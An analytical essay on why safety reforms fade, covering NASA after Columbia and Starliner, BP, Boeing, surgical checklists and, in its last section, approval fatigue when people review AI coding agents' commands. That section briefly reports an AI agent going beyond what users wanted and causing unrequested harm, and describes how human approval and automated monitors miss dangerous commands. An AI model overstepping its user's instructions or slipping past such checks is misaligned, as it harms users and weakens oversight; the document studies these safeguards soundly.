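The model adds launch pressure to the complacency loop that Marais and Leveson had described. When managers meet a launch target, the people above them expect more, which increases the pressure. Pressure and budget cuts both lower the priority of safety work, and each problem engineers fix makes everyone a little more confident that they can do without that work. Risk rises unnoticed, often for years, until an accident frightens managers into restoring the safety effort and the cycle starts over.

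Managers are wrong to take quiet years as proof that the cuts did no harm. Suppose the cuts double the chance of losing a crew, from one flight in 100 to one in 50, in a programme that flies six times a year. The chance of a year without an accident would fall only from 94% to 89%, so one such year is almost no evidence that the cuts were safe. On average, the programme would fly for about eight years after the cuts before an accident, and the managers who made them might well have retired with excellent records by then.

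Dulac and colleagues concluded that an organisation should examine its safety most carefully when things seem to be going best. Funding for that work is also hardest to get at those times.

### Simulating the Independent Technical Authority

The Columbia board wanted the programme that had to meet the launch dates to lose control of the shuttle's technical requirements and the power to waive them. NASA responded by creating the Independent Technical Authority. The chief engineer gave named experts, called technical warrant holders, the final say on requirements for a particular system, such as the orbiter, or for an engineering discipline. They did not report to any programme manager, and headquarters funded their work from a pool. On questions of human safety, they had the same authority as a programme manager, and either side could take a disagreement to headquarters. The warrant holders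 depended on "trusted agents" around the agency to collect data and do analysis.

NASA asked Dulac and colleagues to work out how to tell whether the new authority was working. They listed about 250 ways the authority could go wrong and extended their model to include it. The full model has nine connected parts, including the launch rate, the ageing of the shuttles, the safety budget, the experience of the staff and the credibility of the authority itself. They ran the model 200 times, each time varying the settings that described the authority by up to 30% in either direction.

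The runs fell into two groups. In more than 75% of them the authority succeeded. Its effectiveness rose quickly to a maximum and stayed high for a long time, but then it slipped, because people began to regard safety as a solved problem and moved resources to more urgent work. The decline levelled off, and risk stayed low for most of the simulated period. (A serious incident did arrive in the sample run at around month 850, about 70 years in, which is an age that no real shuttle was going to reach.)

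In the remaining runs, the authority rose just as fast and then collapsed. It had too few staff, too little money or too little support, and its decisions lost influence. Accidents followed and brought new money for safety, but by then the warrant holders had lost so much credibility that they could make little use of it. Safety staff, overwhelmed by problems, issued many waivers so that the shuttle could keep flying.

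This explains why waivers were a poor warning sign in the model. They accumulated only once risk was already rising steeply, so a manager who waited for the waiver count to rise would find out too late. The count is also easy to keep down without fixing the underlying problem. Crippen and colleagues observed that the real shuttle programme, reacting to criticism of its many waivers, recorded the fuel tank's shortcomings in a "Verification Limitations Document" so that no waivers would be necessary. The tank still fell short of its requirements, but the number of waivers did not increase.

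The number of incidents under investigation gave an earlier signal. At first the staff can keep up by investigating faster, but beyond some point they investigate less thoroughly. Their fixes then get worse, which leads to more incidents. This measure fails if people have stopped reporting problems. Dulac and colleagues thought the most promising early sign was whether the authority could still recruit the best engineers. People inside an organisation can tell which jobs carry prestige, so long before any accident occurs, good engineers will stop applying to an office that nobody listens to. NASA could have tracked this using applications, turnover and the quality of the people appointed.

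All of these results come from a simulation. The 75% is a share of simulated runs and depends on the ranges the modellers chose, so it does not estimate a real safety office's chance of surviving. They based the model partly on accident reports and interviews about NASA's safety culture, and they built in the link from success to complacency themselves. The simulation therefore can't be evidence for that link, but it can show what would follow from it, including the less obvious result that waivers lag behind risk. Dulac and colleagues said the indicators still needed to be tested on the real organisation. The programme they were modelling also helped to pay for the work, although they did list ways it could fail.

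They did find one weakness that can be seen without a simulation. Separate funding and a separate chain of command protected the warrant holders from the programmes, but their trusted agents still worked on the projects and answered to project schedules. The warrant holders were therefore less independent than the organisation chart suggested, because all their data came from people under schedule pressure.

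### What became of the authority

The real technical authority was changed too soon to follow either of the model's curves. Michael Griffin became NASA's administrator in 2005, and within about a year he began moving technical authority from the network of warrant holders to the existing engineering organisations. None of the model's nine parts represents a new leader with different ideas.

Griffin did not want programme managers to set their own safety requirements. In an April 2006 email to senior staff, he wrote that engineers would set the requirements for safe operation and certify that these were good enough. The programme manager would certify that the programme had met them, and the safety organisation would certify that the manager was right. The engineers would answer to the directors of NASA's field centres and the programme managers to headquarters, so the administrator would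 be the only superior they shared.

Griffin gave his reasons in *The Role of Governance*, a short article for NASA's managers. A programme has to finish on time and within budget, while engineers want to do things perfectly at any cost. He argued that if both answer to the same person below the top, one side will end up dominating and harm either the project or the institution. He also wanted NASA's own engineers to be clearly accountable for its technical products. An outside network of experts can blur that accountability, because an engineer may feel that catching a problem is the warrant holder's job.

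NASA maintained that it had kept the reform and changed only its form, and its *Technical Authority FAQs* describes the revised arrangement as carrying out the Columbia board's recommendation. On paper, the arrangement does keep engineers out of the programme's chain of command. But it also gives the authority to people in the organisations that do the programmes' work, which makes the trusted agents' divided loyalties more widespread. The board had specifically complained that safety staff depended on programmes and centres for funds. Whether the change repaired the reform or began to erode it depends on how often an engineer under the new system would really stop a programme, which can't be determined from an organisation chart.

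Griffin gave the example of the shuttle's second flight after Columbia, in July 2006. The programme wanted to launch, but the engineering and safety chiefs appealed because foam might still break off some parts of the tank. The dispute reached Griffin, which he took as proof that the process worked well. He decided to launch, and the crew came home safely. He was right that a serious objection had reached the top under the objectors' own names, which had not happened with Columbia. The safe landing is much weaker evidence that his decision was sound, because the shuttle had also landed safely after almost all earlier flights on which it shed foam.

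The advisory panel saw improvement too. Its report on 2007 described mission meetings as open and vigorous and said dissent was welcome, a "refreshing contrast to times past". The panel credited Griffin with safety gains but urged NASA to find ways to preserve them, because a new president might soon replace him.

### The Starliner test flight

Problems with Boeing's Starliner capsule later strained these arrangements. After the shuttle retired in 2011, NASA paid Boeing and SpaceX to develop their own spacecraft and carry its astronauts to the space station. Starliner flew without a crew in December 2019 and May 2022, and thrusters failed on both flights. NASA accepted the risk of more thruster trouble and launched two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, in June 2024. As they approached the station, five thrusters failed and the capsule could no longer move forward. Controllers recovered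 four of them, and it docked. NASA brought the capsule back empty. The astronauts, whose mission was supposed to last about a week, came home on a SpaceX capsule nine months after launch.

NASA published the findings of an independent investigation on 19 February 2026 and classed the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, which also includes the losses of Challenger and Columbia. The agency conceded that wanting two companies able to fly astronauts had influenced its engineering and operational decisions. *We failed them*, in The Space Review, gives the fullest account of the 312-page report. Investigators interviewed 66 people and named three root causes. NASA had taken a hands-off approach to the contract, so it knew too little about the spacecraft. Boeing had done inadequate systems engineering, which let the thrusters operate outside their qualified range. The programme's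 commitment to having two providers had also led it to accept more risk.

Much of this would have been familiar to the Columbia board. The hands-off contract resembles the switch from oversight to insight in 1996. For 41 months of the five years before the crewed flight, the programme was within six months of a scheduled launch, much like the shuttle teams after Columbia. Some interviewees felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it was safe. In a letter to staff quoted by NASASpaceflight (2026), NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, wrote that investigations of the two earlier flights often stopped at the immediate cause of a fault, "treated it with a fix", or accepted the fault as unexplained. He also criticised the Commercial Crew Program for initially investigating itself, and said that concern for its reputation had influenced the decision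 not to declare a mishap, although the costs were a hundred times the threshold for declaring one.

People could object, but doing so was unpleasant. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) had called open retaliation against people who raised safety concerns "exceedingly unlikely" and reported no sign of it. The investigators' interviews don't contradict this, but people described yelling in meetings and managers who seemed to be lobbying for the capsule, and one said that opposing them felt like pushing a rock uphill. Pressure like this can discourage objections even when nobody is punished for them. The management scholar Roberto (2026) saw a resemblance to an earlier failed mission he had studied, in which technical experts had also found it hard to share bad news.

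The reforms after Columbia appear to have partly worked. The investigators called the leadership "overly risk-tolerant", but they also found that the mission was "ultimately successful in preserving crew safety" (quoted in Michigan Public, 2026). The engineers' doubts changed nothing in 2003, but in 2024 NASA decided against putting its astronauts back in the capsule. Another thruster failed during the empty return, and the loss of one more on the same axis would have killed anyone on board. NASA had an easier choice in 2024, because the astronauts could wait on a space station for another company's capsule, which Columbia's crew could not do.

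The advisory panel's next annual report came out six days after the Starliner findings. It found that NASA had used fixed-price contracts too early, for spacecraft that were still under development, and that this had reduced NASA's ability to oversee them, according to Military Aerospace's *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026). The panel wanted technical authority to have consistent standards, adequate resources, sustained support from leaders and assured independence from cost and schedule. It also asked for prompt declarations of mishaps, according to NASA. More than 20 years after Columbia, NASA's advisers are still asking for its technical authority to be independent. The panel's chair, Susan Helms, was one of the seven task group members who wrote the critical observations in 2005.

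In their model, Dulac and colleagues increased the share of work that NASA contracted out. Risk hardly changed until NASA could no longer integrate and oversee the contractors' work, then rose sharply. If real contracting works this way, an agency could contract out a little more each year and see no harm until it had gone too far. Starliner is consistent with this, but a single spacecraft can't confirm it, particularly since SpaceX flew astronauts successfully under the same programme.

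### BP and Boeing

Two companies, one of them BP, had a second disaster within a few years of promising reform. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. A panel led by the former US secretary of state James Baker reported in 2007 that BP had relied on low rates of personal injury as a sign that its refineries were safe, although a refinery with few such injuries can still explode. In April 2010 a well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico blew out and destroyed the Deepwater Horizon rig, killing 11 people. Managers from BP and the rig's owner were on board that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to keep someone off work for a day.

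BP may have failed to pass the lesson on rather than forgotten it. The Baker panel reviewed BP's five US refineries, and drilling was a separate part of the business. But the work at Texas City was also incomplete. In October 2009 the US workplace safety regulator proposed a fine of $87 million, mostly for hazards that BP had agreed to fix after the explosion. BP disputed the fine.

Boeing's case has a similar gap. Two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed their noses down. Boeing created a new safety organisation, and Congress tightened the rules for certifying aircraft designs. In January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight, because factory workers had removed it and refitted it without its four bolts. Unlike the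 crashes, which came from a bad design, the blowout came from bad assembly, so a better review of software would not have found the missing bolts.

The missing bolts also show how a check can fail when it depends on a record. Boeing's procedures required staff to log the removal of such a panel, which would have triggered an inspection after it was refitted. Staff didn't log the removal, so nobody inspected the panel. Seven weeks after the panel blew out, an expert review that Congress had ordered in response to the crashes reported that senior managers and the rest of the workforce saw Boeing's safety culture very differently.

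After Starliner's first flight in 2019, reviewers found organisational as well as technical problems, and Boeing promised lasting improvements to its engineering boards and testing, according to NASA. In February 2026, Boeing responded to the new report by saying it had driven "significant cultural changes across the team". That may well be true, but since Boeing had made a similar promise before, outsiders would need evidence beyond the announcement.

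The BP and Boeing cases suggest that a reform can fail without wearing down, because it protects only the place where the last accident happened. In its report on 2007, the advisory panel praised NASA for continuing to work on foam, but warned that the effort could distract people from hazards unrelated to the Columbia accident.

### Do organisations forget?

A study of a whole industry can give a better idea of how common forgetting is than case histories of disasters can. Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler studied pharmaceutical companies in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015). They found that companies turned their attention to safety after a serious error. As time passed without another, the companies shifted their attention to other goals, such as innovation, and errors became more likely again. The model of Dulac and colleagues has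 roughly the same oscillation, but Haunschild and her colleagues found it in real companies, including those that had no famous disaster.

Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai found a more encouraging result in *Failing to Learn?* (2010), a study of organisations that launch rockets into orbit. These organisations learned more from failed launches than from successful ones, and forgot those lessons more slowly. Knowledge gained from an accident may therefore be among the most durable safety knowledge an organisation has, though it still fades. Neither study establishes how long reforms last after a fatal accident. Failed satellite launches are expensive but fairly common, so engineers get regular reminders. NASA's human spaceflight programme, by contrast, went 17 years between its last two fatal accidents, long enough for many people who remembered the first to leave.

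Reforms that last are harder to notice, because major inquiries usually follow accidents. After Columbia, NASA set up the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, whose experts independently test and analyse risky projects. The centre was still doing this in 2025, according to NASA's *2025 NESC Technical Update*. Congress also began requiring the advisory panel to report every year, as NASA notes on the panel's page, and the reports still appear. The US Navy's submarine safety programme, which the Columbia board cited as a model, is much older than either reform. Someone who learned about reforms only from accident inquiries would hear far less about these examples than about the post-Challenger safety office, and would be too pessimistic about whether reforms can last.

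An annual update shows that a centre still exists, but a centre whose work had become a ritual could publish one too. The shuttle's clean record after the Columbia accident doesn't prove that the reforms worked either. The shuttle flew 22 more times before it retired, and every crew came home. Before those flights, it had lost two crews in 113 missions. If the reforms had achieved nothing and the risk had stayed at that level, NASA would still have had about two chances in three of completing all 22 flights safely.

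## Surgical checklists before and after they became compulsory

Surgery offers far more data than spaceflight because surgeons perform hundreds of millions of operations a year. Researchers can therefore compare deaths before and after hospitals adopt a safeguard. The best-measured safeguard is the Surgical Safety Checklist, a 19-item list that the World Health Organization (WHO) launched in 2008. It did very well in a study of eight hospitals, but results since then have varied widely.

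### Three pauses

The surgical team stops three times and goes through the items aloud. "Sign in" comes before the anaesthetic, while the patient is usually awake and can correct a mistake. At least a nurse and an anaesthetist confirm the patient's identity, the operation and the part of the body it involves. They also go over allergies, breathing problems and the risk of heavy bleeding. Somebody in the hospital generally knows all this already, but saying it aloud informs the others who will need it, so that a nurse hears about an allergy before fetching an antibiotic.

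"Time out" comes just before the first cut and is the team's last chance to catch a mistake such as operating on the wrong knee. The whole team takes part. Everyone gives their name and role, the surgeon describes the critical steps and likely blood loss, and the anaesthetist and nurses raise their own concerns. The team also confirms that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics within the past hour. A junior nurse who has already spoken during the introductions may find it easier to speak again when something looks wrong.

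"Sign out" comes before the patient leaves the operating room. A nurse confirms that the counts of needles, sponges and instruments are complete and that any specimen has the right label, and the team discusses the patient's recovery. Catching a missing sponge at this point is a nuisance, but it can spare the patient another operation later.

If a nurse ticks every box alone at a computer, the checklist provides none of these benefits, because nobody else learns anything or has a chance to object.

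### From eight hospitals to whole countries

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals, from large ones in London and Seattle to a rural one in Ifakara, Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the checklist was introduced and 3,955 afterwards, in the same operating rooms. Deaths in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with a major complication from 11.0% to 7.0%. They gave no confidence intervals (the ranges of effects reasonably compatible with the data). A rough calculation from their rates gives a 95% interval of 18% to 65% for the relative fall in deaths, and 26% to 45% for complications. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement, but its size was quite uncertain.

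These hospitals got much more than the checklist itself. Each had a local investigator in charge and the support of its administrators. The researchers told each hospital where its care was falling short, and local teams fitted the checklist into their own routine. The lead investigators sent a training video, held a teleconference with each team and visited every site. Three hospitals also changed where they gave antibiotics. Across all eight hospitals, the share of patients who got antibiotics properly rose from 56% to 83%.

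The WHO estimated that worldwide use of the checklist could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year, and Britain's National Health Service started a national programme within weeks of the results. In Ontario, Canada, the health ministry required hospitals to report publicly, from July 2010, how often they used a checklist, though it did not require them to use one. More than a third of the hospitals in the main study of the policy started using a checklist in April 2010 alone.

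*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared operations at 101 hospitals during two three-month periods, one ending three months before each hospital adopted a checklist and the other starting three months after. There were 109,341 operations in the first period and 106,370 in the second. Deaths within 30 days or in hospital fell from 0.71% (95% interval 0.66% to 0.76%) to 0.65% (0.60% to 0.70%). The adjusted odds of death were 9% lower, with an interval from 20% lower to 3% higher. Complications barely changed, going from 3.86% to 3.82%, and the interval for their odds ran from 10% lower to 3% higher. Six hospitals had significantly fewer complications and three had significantly more, which is close to what chance would produce among 101 hospitals. After June 2010, hospitals across the province always reported using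 the checklist in at least 98% of operations.

Scotland also made the checklist compulsory, between 2008 and 2010, and its figures look much better. In *Reducing Surgical Mortality in Scotland*, Ramsay, Haynes and colleagues examined 6.8 million hospital admissions with an operation between 2000 and 2014. Mortality was almost flat before the checklist, fell by about 0.07 percentage points a year while it was being introduced, and fell more slowly after that. By 2014 it was 0.46% (0.42% to 0.50%), compared with the 0.72% (0.59% to 0.85%) projected from the earlier trend. They estimated the reduction at 37%, with an interval of 18% to 55%.

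Patients who did not have operations showed no such improvement, so a general improvement in Scottish hospitals is an unlikely cause. Better anaesthesia or surgical technique could still explain the fall, since either would have helped only surgical patients, and the same national programme was also working to prevent infections and blood clots. Two of the researchers, Alex Haynes and Atul Gawande, had helped to design the checklist, and a third worked for the Scottish government. The researchers acknowledged they could not show that the checklist caused the fall. Even so, Scotland's results make it hard to blame compulsion alone for the results in Ontario.

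### Ticked and spoken

The Ontario figures came from the hospitals themselves, and nobody compared them with what happened in the operating rooms. In *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025) compared video and sound recordings of 45 operations in one gynaecological operating room in Copenhagen with the checklists a nurse had ticked off in the patients' electronic records. According to the records, staff had completed 89% of the items (84% to 94%), but the recordings showed that they completed 47% (43% to 50%).

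All 45 operations had a time-out, so a manager who checked only whether it took place would have seen a perfect score. The time-out typically lasted about 40 seconds. According to the records, team members introduced themselves in 43 operations, but they actually did so in three. Nurses ticked the item on antibiotics for 31 patients, but somebody mentioned it for only five. The gynaecologists took part in the sign-in only twice.

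Some of this gap comes from strict scoring. Møller and colleagues credited an item only if somebody said it aloud at the right time. Staff had checked the anaesthesia machine and the device that measures blood oxygen, but rarely said so. They counted the sponges and instruments aloud in every operation, but often too early to get credit. The patients were therefore safer than a score of 47% suggests. But a silent check doesn't help the rest of the team, and an early sponge count can miss a sponge that goes in later. The record also left out some checks that staff had done. They confirmed all 45 patients' identities aloud, but the nurse ticked the box for only 39.

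One operating room is a small sample, but other observers have found similar gaps. Surgical Safety Technologies, a company that records operations and so has an obvious interest in the result, describes a study in which staff reported completing 95.5% of time-out items but video showed they had completed only 46.8%. *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates*, a study of day and night shifts in gynaecology, reports that 93% of patients' charts contained the form, but only 22% of the forms were complete.

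Some teams do much better than the one in Copenhagen. *Using OR Black Box Technology to Determine Quality Improvement Outcomes* (2024) covers almost 2,000 operations recorded before a training project. The teams held a time out in 99.9% of the operations, with a quality score of 73%, but held a debrief at the end in only 67%.

Teams almost everywhere seem to neglect the sign out, the checklist's last pause. The time out has a natural trigger because the surgeon is about to cut, but nothing in the operation forces anyone to start the sign out. A reminder with no fixed moment is easy to skip, however sensible its items are, and by the end of the operation the surgeon may be leaving and the next patient waiting.

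### Why the results differ

A follow-up article by Urbach and colleagues, *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), was subtitled "Overpromised or Underdelivered?" Many supporters of the checklist answered that it was underdelivered. In an editorial published with the original study, the Harvard patient-safety expert Lucian Leape doubted that hospitals were using the checklist as often as they reported, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* (2014). If he was right, ritual compliance was widespread in Ontario, and the original study measured the effect of ticking boxes rather than of doing the checks.

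Møller's recordings make this believable, but they come from another country and a later decade. Leape's explanation also predicts that patients should do better when teams complete the checklist properly, and results from one Dutch hospital seemed to support this. After the checklist became compulsory there, staff completed it fully in only 39% of operations. The odds of death for those patients were 77% lower than before, and they were no lower for anyone else. But staff are more likely to skip items in a desperate emergency, when the patient is already more likely to die. Adjusting for differences between the patients cut the apparent benefit to 56% (30% to 72%), and the adjustment may well have missed some differences. *Impact of team performance on the surgical safety checklist on patient outcomes*, by Al Abbas, Meier and colleagues, used operating-room recordings and, according to Møller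 and colleagues, also linked good execution to better outcomes, but a team that does the checklist well probably does other things well too, which could explain some of the link.

Other critics blamed the way Ontario introduced the checklist. People who had led its adoption in Canada, including some who had worked on the eight-hospital study, attacked the Ontario research in a Longwoods article. A common complaint was that hospitals had handed out educational material without training anyone. That isn't quite fair, because 97 of the 101 hospitals told Urbach and colleagues that they had used an educational programme or some other special effort. But the province didn't require team training, and nobody knows how good those programmes were. In South Carolina, hospitals that completed a voluntary programme with local support cut mortality by 22%, according to Ramsay and colleagues. Hospitals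 that volunteer for such a programme and finish it may already be better at improving care, so the comparison with Ontario can at most suggest that the way a checklist is introduced matters.

One of the weaker explanations, offered by several critics, is that three months was too short for new habits to form. Haynes and colleagues began collecting their "after" data in the first week of use and still found a large effect. In Scotland, mortality fell fastest while hospitals were introducing the checklist. Urbach and colleagues also tried longer and shorter periods and got similar results.

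The Ontario study covered more than 200,000 operations, easily enough to detect a halving of deaths, so it rules out an effect as large as the first study's best estimate. Its finding of "no significant reduction" is still compatible with a smaller benefit. If the drop from 0.71% to 0.65% was real and the checklist caused it, about 64 fewer people died in those three months, which would be an excellent result for a few minutes of talking per operation.

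The first study also gave hospitals like Ontario's less reason to expect an improvement than its headline figures suggest. In its four hospitals in rich countries, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a difference that chance could explain (P = 0.18). Deaths fell clearly only in the poorer countries, from 2.1% to 1.0%. Complications fell clearly in both groups, but the fall at one rich-country hospital is puzzling. For 94% of patients, its staff were already carrying out all six of the safety steps that the researchers tracked. That figure didn't change, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The new team briefings might explain the improvement, since the hospital hadn't held any before and the researchers couldn't measure how well teams did them. Staff may also have worked more carefully because they knew they were in a study. Haynes and colleagues found that having an observer in the room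 made no difference to the results, but everyone knew about the project even when no observer was there.

Reviews of the wider research suggest that the first result was too optimistic for rich countries. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* (de Jager, McKenna and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 25 studies, only two of them randomised. Complications fell in places with few resources, but the checklist did not appear to work in developed countries, according to AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety. In several studies deaths fell although complications did not, which is odd because the checklist is supposed to save lives by preventing complications.

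There is better evidence that the checklist helps. In a randomised trial in Norway, which Haugen and colleagues published in the Annals of Surgery in 2015, complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% with the checklist, so it is hard to argue that it does nothing in a rich country.

Newer reviews haven't settled the matter. *Safety of surgery* describes a May 2023 search that found only three meta-analyses of the WHO checklist suitable for assessment. In *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, Qaiser, Noman and colleagues (2024) describe acceptance as still limited in developing countries, where de Jager and colleagues found the benefit. Habtie, Feleke and colleagues (2025) reviewed how completely teams use the checklist in *Beyond compliance*, and called for continuous monitoring and support.

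Most likely, the checklist has a modest effect in hospitals that already do most of its steps, and Ontario's hospitals lost some of that effect through half-hearted use. The size of the loss can't be determined because the province collected records of completion but no observations of the checklist in use.

### Where the checklist kept working

Advice on surgical checklists nearly always includes adapting them to the hospital. This may help win people over, but there is little evidence that it is enough to keep a checklist working. The eight original hospitals adapted theirs, and so did Scotland's. The department in Copenhagen also adapted its checklist, expanding it to 28 items, but its staff still left out more than half of them. In Ontario, the effect didn't vary much with the version a hospital used, although only nine hospitals were known to have written their own.

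Team training has more support. Urbach and colleagues noted that, apart from the eight-hospital study, the studies with large effects had either combined the checklist with extensive team training or used a much broader set of checklists, so it is unclear whether the training made the checklist work or produced most of the benefit itself. Retraining may also help when staff no longer use a checklist properly. After two academic hospitals redesigned and reintroduced their checklists, staff completed more items and followed them more faithfully, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Transforming team performance through reimplementation of the surgical safety checklist*. Patient outcomes also seemed to improve, though that analysis was exploratory.

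The evidence on whether surgeons should lead the checklist is mixed. In a case described by ECRI (2014), a hospital that had expected surgeons to run it gave the job to a nurse, because a surgeon in charge might discourage others from speaking up. But leaving it to the nurses has a drawback too. Hannam, Glass and colleagues, in *A prospective, observational study of the effects of implementation strategy on compliance*, observed 100 operations at one of the original eight hospitals and 100 at a similar neighbour that had adopted the checklist on its own. Staff did the time out in 99% of operations at the original hospital and 48% at the neighbour. But two or more of the professional groups took an active part more often at the neighbour, where surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses shared the leadership, than at the original hospital, where nurses always led. With only two hospitals, it is hard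 to be sure that leadership caused the difference. Still, the hospital with the better completion rate had the less attentive teams, which is a good reason not to judge a checklist by its completion rate.

Scotland also gave staff regular feedback. Hospitals displayed charts of checklist use in every surgical suite, pointed out differences between operating rooms and shared what worked at national meetings twice a year. The feedback probably kept staff interested, but the example Ramsay and colleagues give is a chart of how often teams used the checklist, much like Ontario's public figures. The researchers did not assess how well teams carried out the checklist, so Scotland's success doesn't prove that its teams avoided ritual compliance.

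A listener who cares about the answers may help as well. In *Adherence to the Pediatric Preinduction Checklist Is Improved When Parents Are Engaged*, observers watched staff go through a checklist before 484 children's operations. They scored six items a parent would know about, such as the child's weight and allergies. Staff typically covered five of them aloud when a parent was present and two otherwise. A parent is the person in the room most likely to notice if nobody asks about allergies, but parents may also have been absent from the more rushed cases, which would exaggerate the difference.

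## Why people stop reading what they approve

A surgical team stops for its time-out a few times a day, while a programmer working with an AI coding agent may have to approve something dozens or even hundreds of times. A coding agent is a program, built on a language model, that writes software and acts on the programmer's computer by editing files, running commands and fetching things from the internet. A wrong command can delete a database or publish a password, so these tools often show the programmer a risky command and wait for approval before running it.

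People who are asked to approve many actions, nearly all of them harmless, often pay less attention to each request. This is called approval fatigue, and it weakens a safeguard that is strong in principle, because someone who can refuse sees each risky action before it happens.

Suppose that one command in 1,000 is dangerous and that reading a command properly takes 20 seconds. A programmer who gets 100 requests a day would spend about half an hour a day reading them and would find a dangerous one roughly every two weeks. Approving without reading takes a second and, on most days, has the same result. The programmer may not learn about a mistake either, because work carries on as usual even if an approved command sends a private file to the wrong place.

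### Rare targets

Psychologists have found a similar problem in people who search images. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues had volunteers look for targets in cluttered pictures somewhat like X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. These figures come from *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), in which Fleck and Mitroff report much the same pattern in their own experiment.

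Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe and other colleagues asked radiologists to read 100 breast-screening cases, half of which showed cancer. With the radiologists' consent, they also slipped the same 100 cases into a hospital's normal workload over many months. There the radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers, more than double the rate when half the cases showed cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, a review from Wolfe's group. People seem to miss even rarer targets more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

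*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, people could still tell them from their surroundings about as well, but they became much more inclined to answer that no target was there. Professionals were no less prone to this than novices. The true shift may be smaller than the pooled figure, because small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which can mean that weaker results went unpublished. Still, the finding suggests that training is unlikely to solve the problem, since an approver may know what a dangerous command looks like and still let one through.

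Caruso and colleagues found a stronger shift when people learned after every picture whether they had been right, so a lack of feedback doesn't seem to explain it. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. A programmer gets much the same confirmation whenever an approved command runs and nothing bad happens. Feedback that emphasises misses seems to work differently. In a mammography task that Caruso and colleagues describe, exaggerated feedback about missed targets made people too ready to report a target.

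In some of these misses, people see the target but have already pressed the usual button. Fleck and Mitroff let half of their 20 volunteers press a key to reverse their previous answer. Volunteers without that key missed 31% of the rarest targets, while those with it missed 10%. An undo button might also help a programmer who clicks "approve" a moment too soon, if the command can be undone. But haste is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image, would also miss more targets when targets were rare, but the later hospital experiment found that they did.

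Looking for a hidden object is also a different task from reading a command in plain view. The laboratory work makes it plausible that approvers drift towards "yes", but we can't use it to estimate how many dangerous commands they miss.

### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, measured this directly for Claude Code, its coding agent. It described the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which it published that August. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. (Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.)

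The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases (13.6%). Auto mode, in which a language model decides whether to allow each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check performed equally well throughout. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve commands from the start.

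Five out of six testers approved a clearly dangerous command before they had seen many prompts, so fatigue within the session can't explain most of the failures. The testers may have picked up the habit of approving prompts in earlier work, not understood the command, or not realized that the prompt required a decision, and a rest break wouldn't fix any of these problems.

The testers may also have had little reason to care, because they were working in an environment set up for the study and would not have had to deal with a deleted database. Programmers might well be more careful with their own code. But people usually try harder when they know they are being evaluated, and Anthropic chose commands that were clearly dangerous. The true rate for working programmers could be much higher than 13.6%, but it would have to be several times higher to match the automated check.

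Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish these numbers. The same article announced that auto mode would become the default for most subscribers, and said that business users of auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. The experiment compared auto mode with the method it was replacing, using the kind of commands auto mode is designed to block. A check that blocks nearly every command will catch nearly all the dangerous ones, and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in this experiment.

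An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, partly answers that objection. In a test on 10,000 real actions by the company's staff, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to go beyond what the user wanted. The second sample is small, but its miss rate is close enough to the later experiment's 11% to suggest that the 11% wasn't just due to easy commands.

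The evidence from real use is weaker. In May and June 2026, Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users had generally chosen their own mode, so those doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the share of harmful sessions would be lower there even if auto mode were no safer.

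### Prompts and plans

People approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people are approving by reflex. But as with the change advisory boards in finance, a high approval rate is weak evidence of this when nearly all the requests are probably harmless.

Users approve nearly every command, but they reject 39% of the plans Claude sometimes presents before starting a larger task, so they do stop and read some requests. A plan usually comes before the work has started and describes the task in ordinary language. Reading it is immediately useful, because a bad plan could waste an afternoon. A command prompt interrupts a task already under way, often in terse technical syntax, and reading it carefully usually just confirms that the command was fine.

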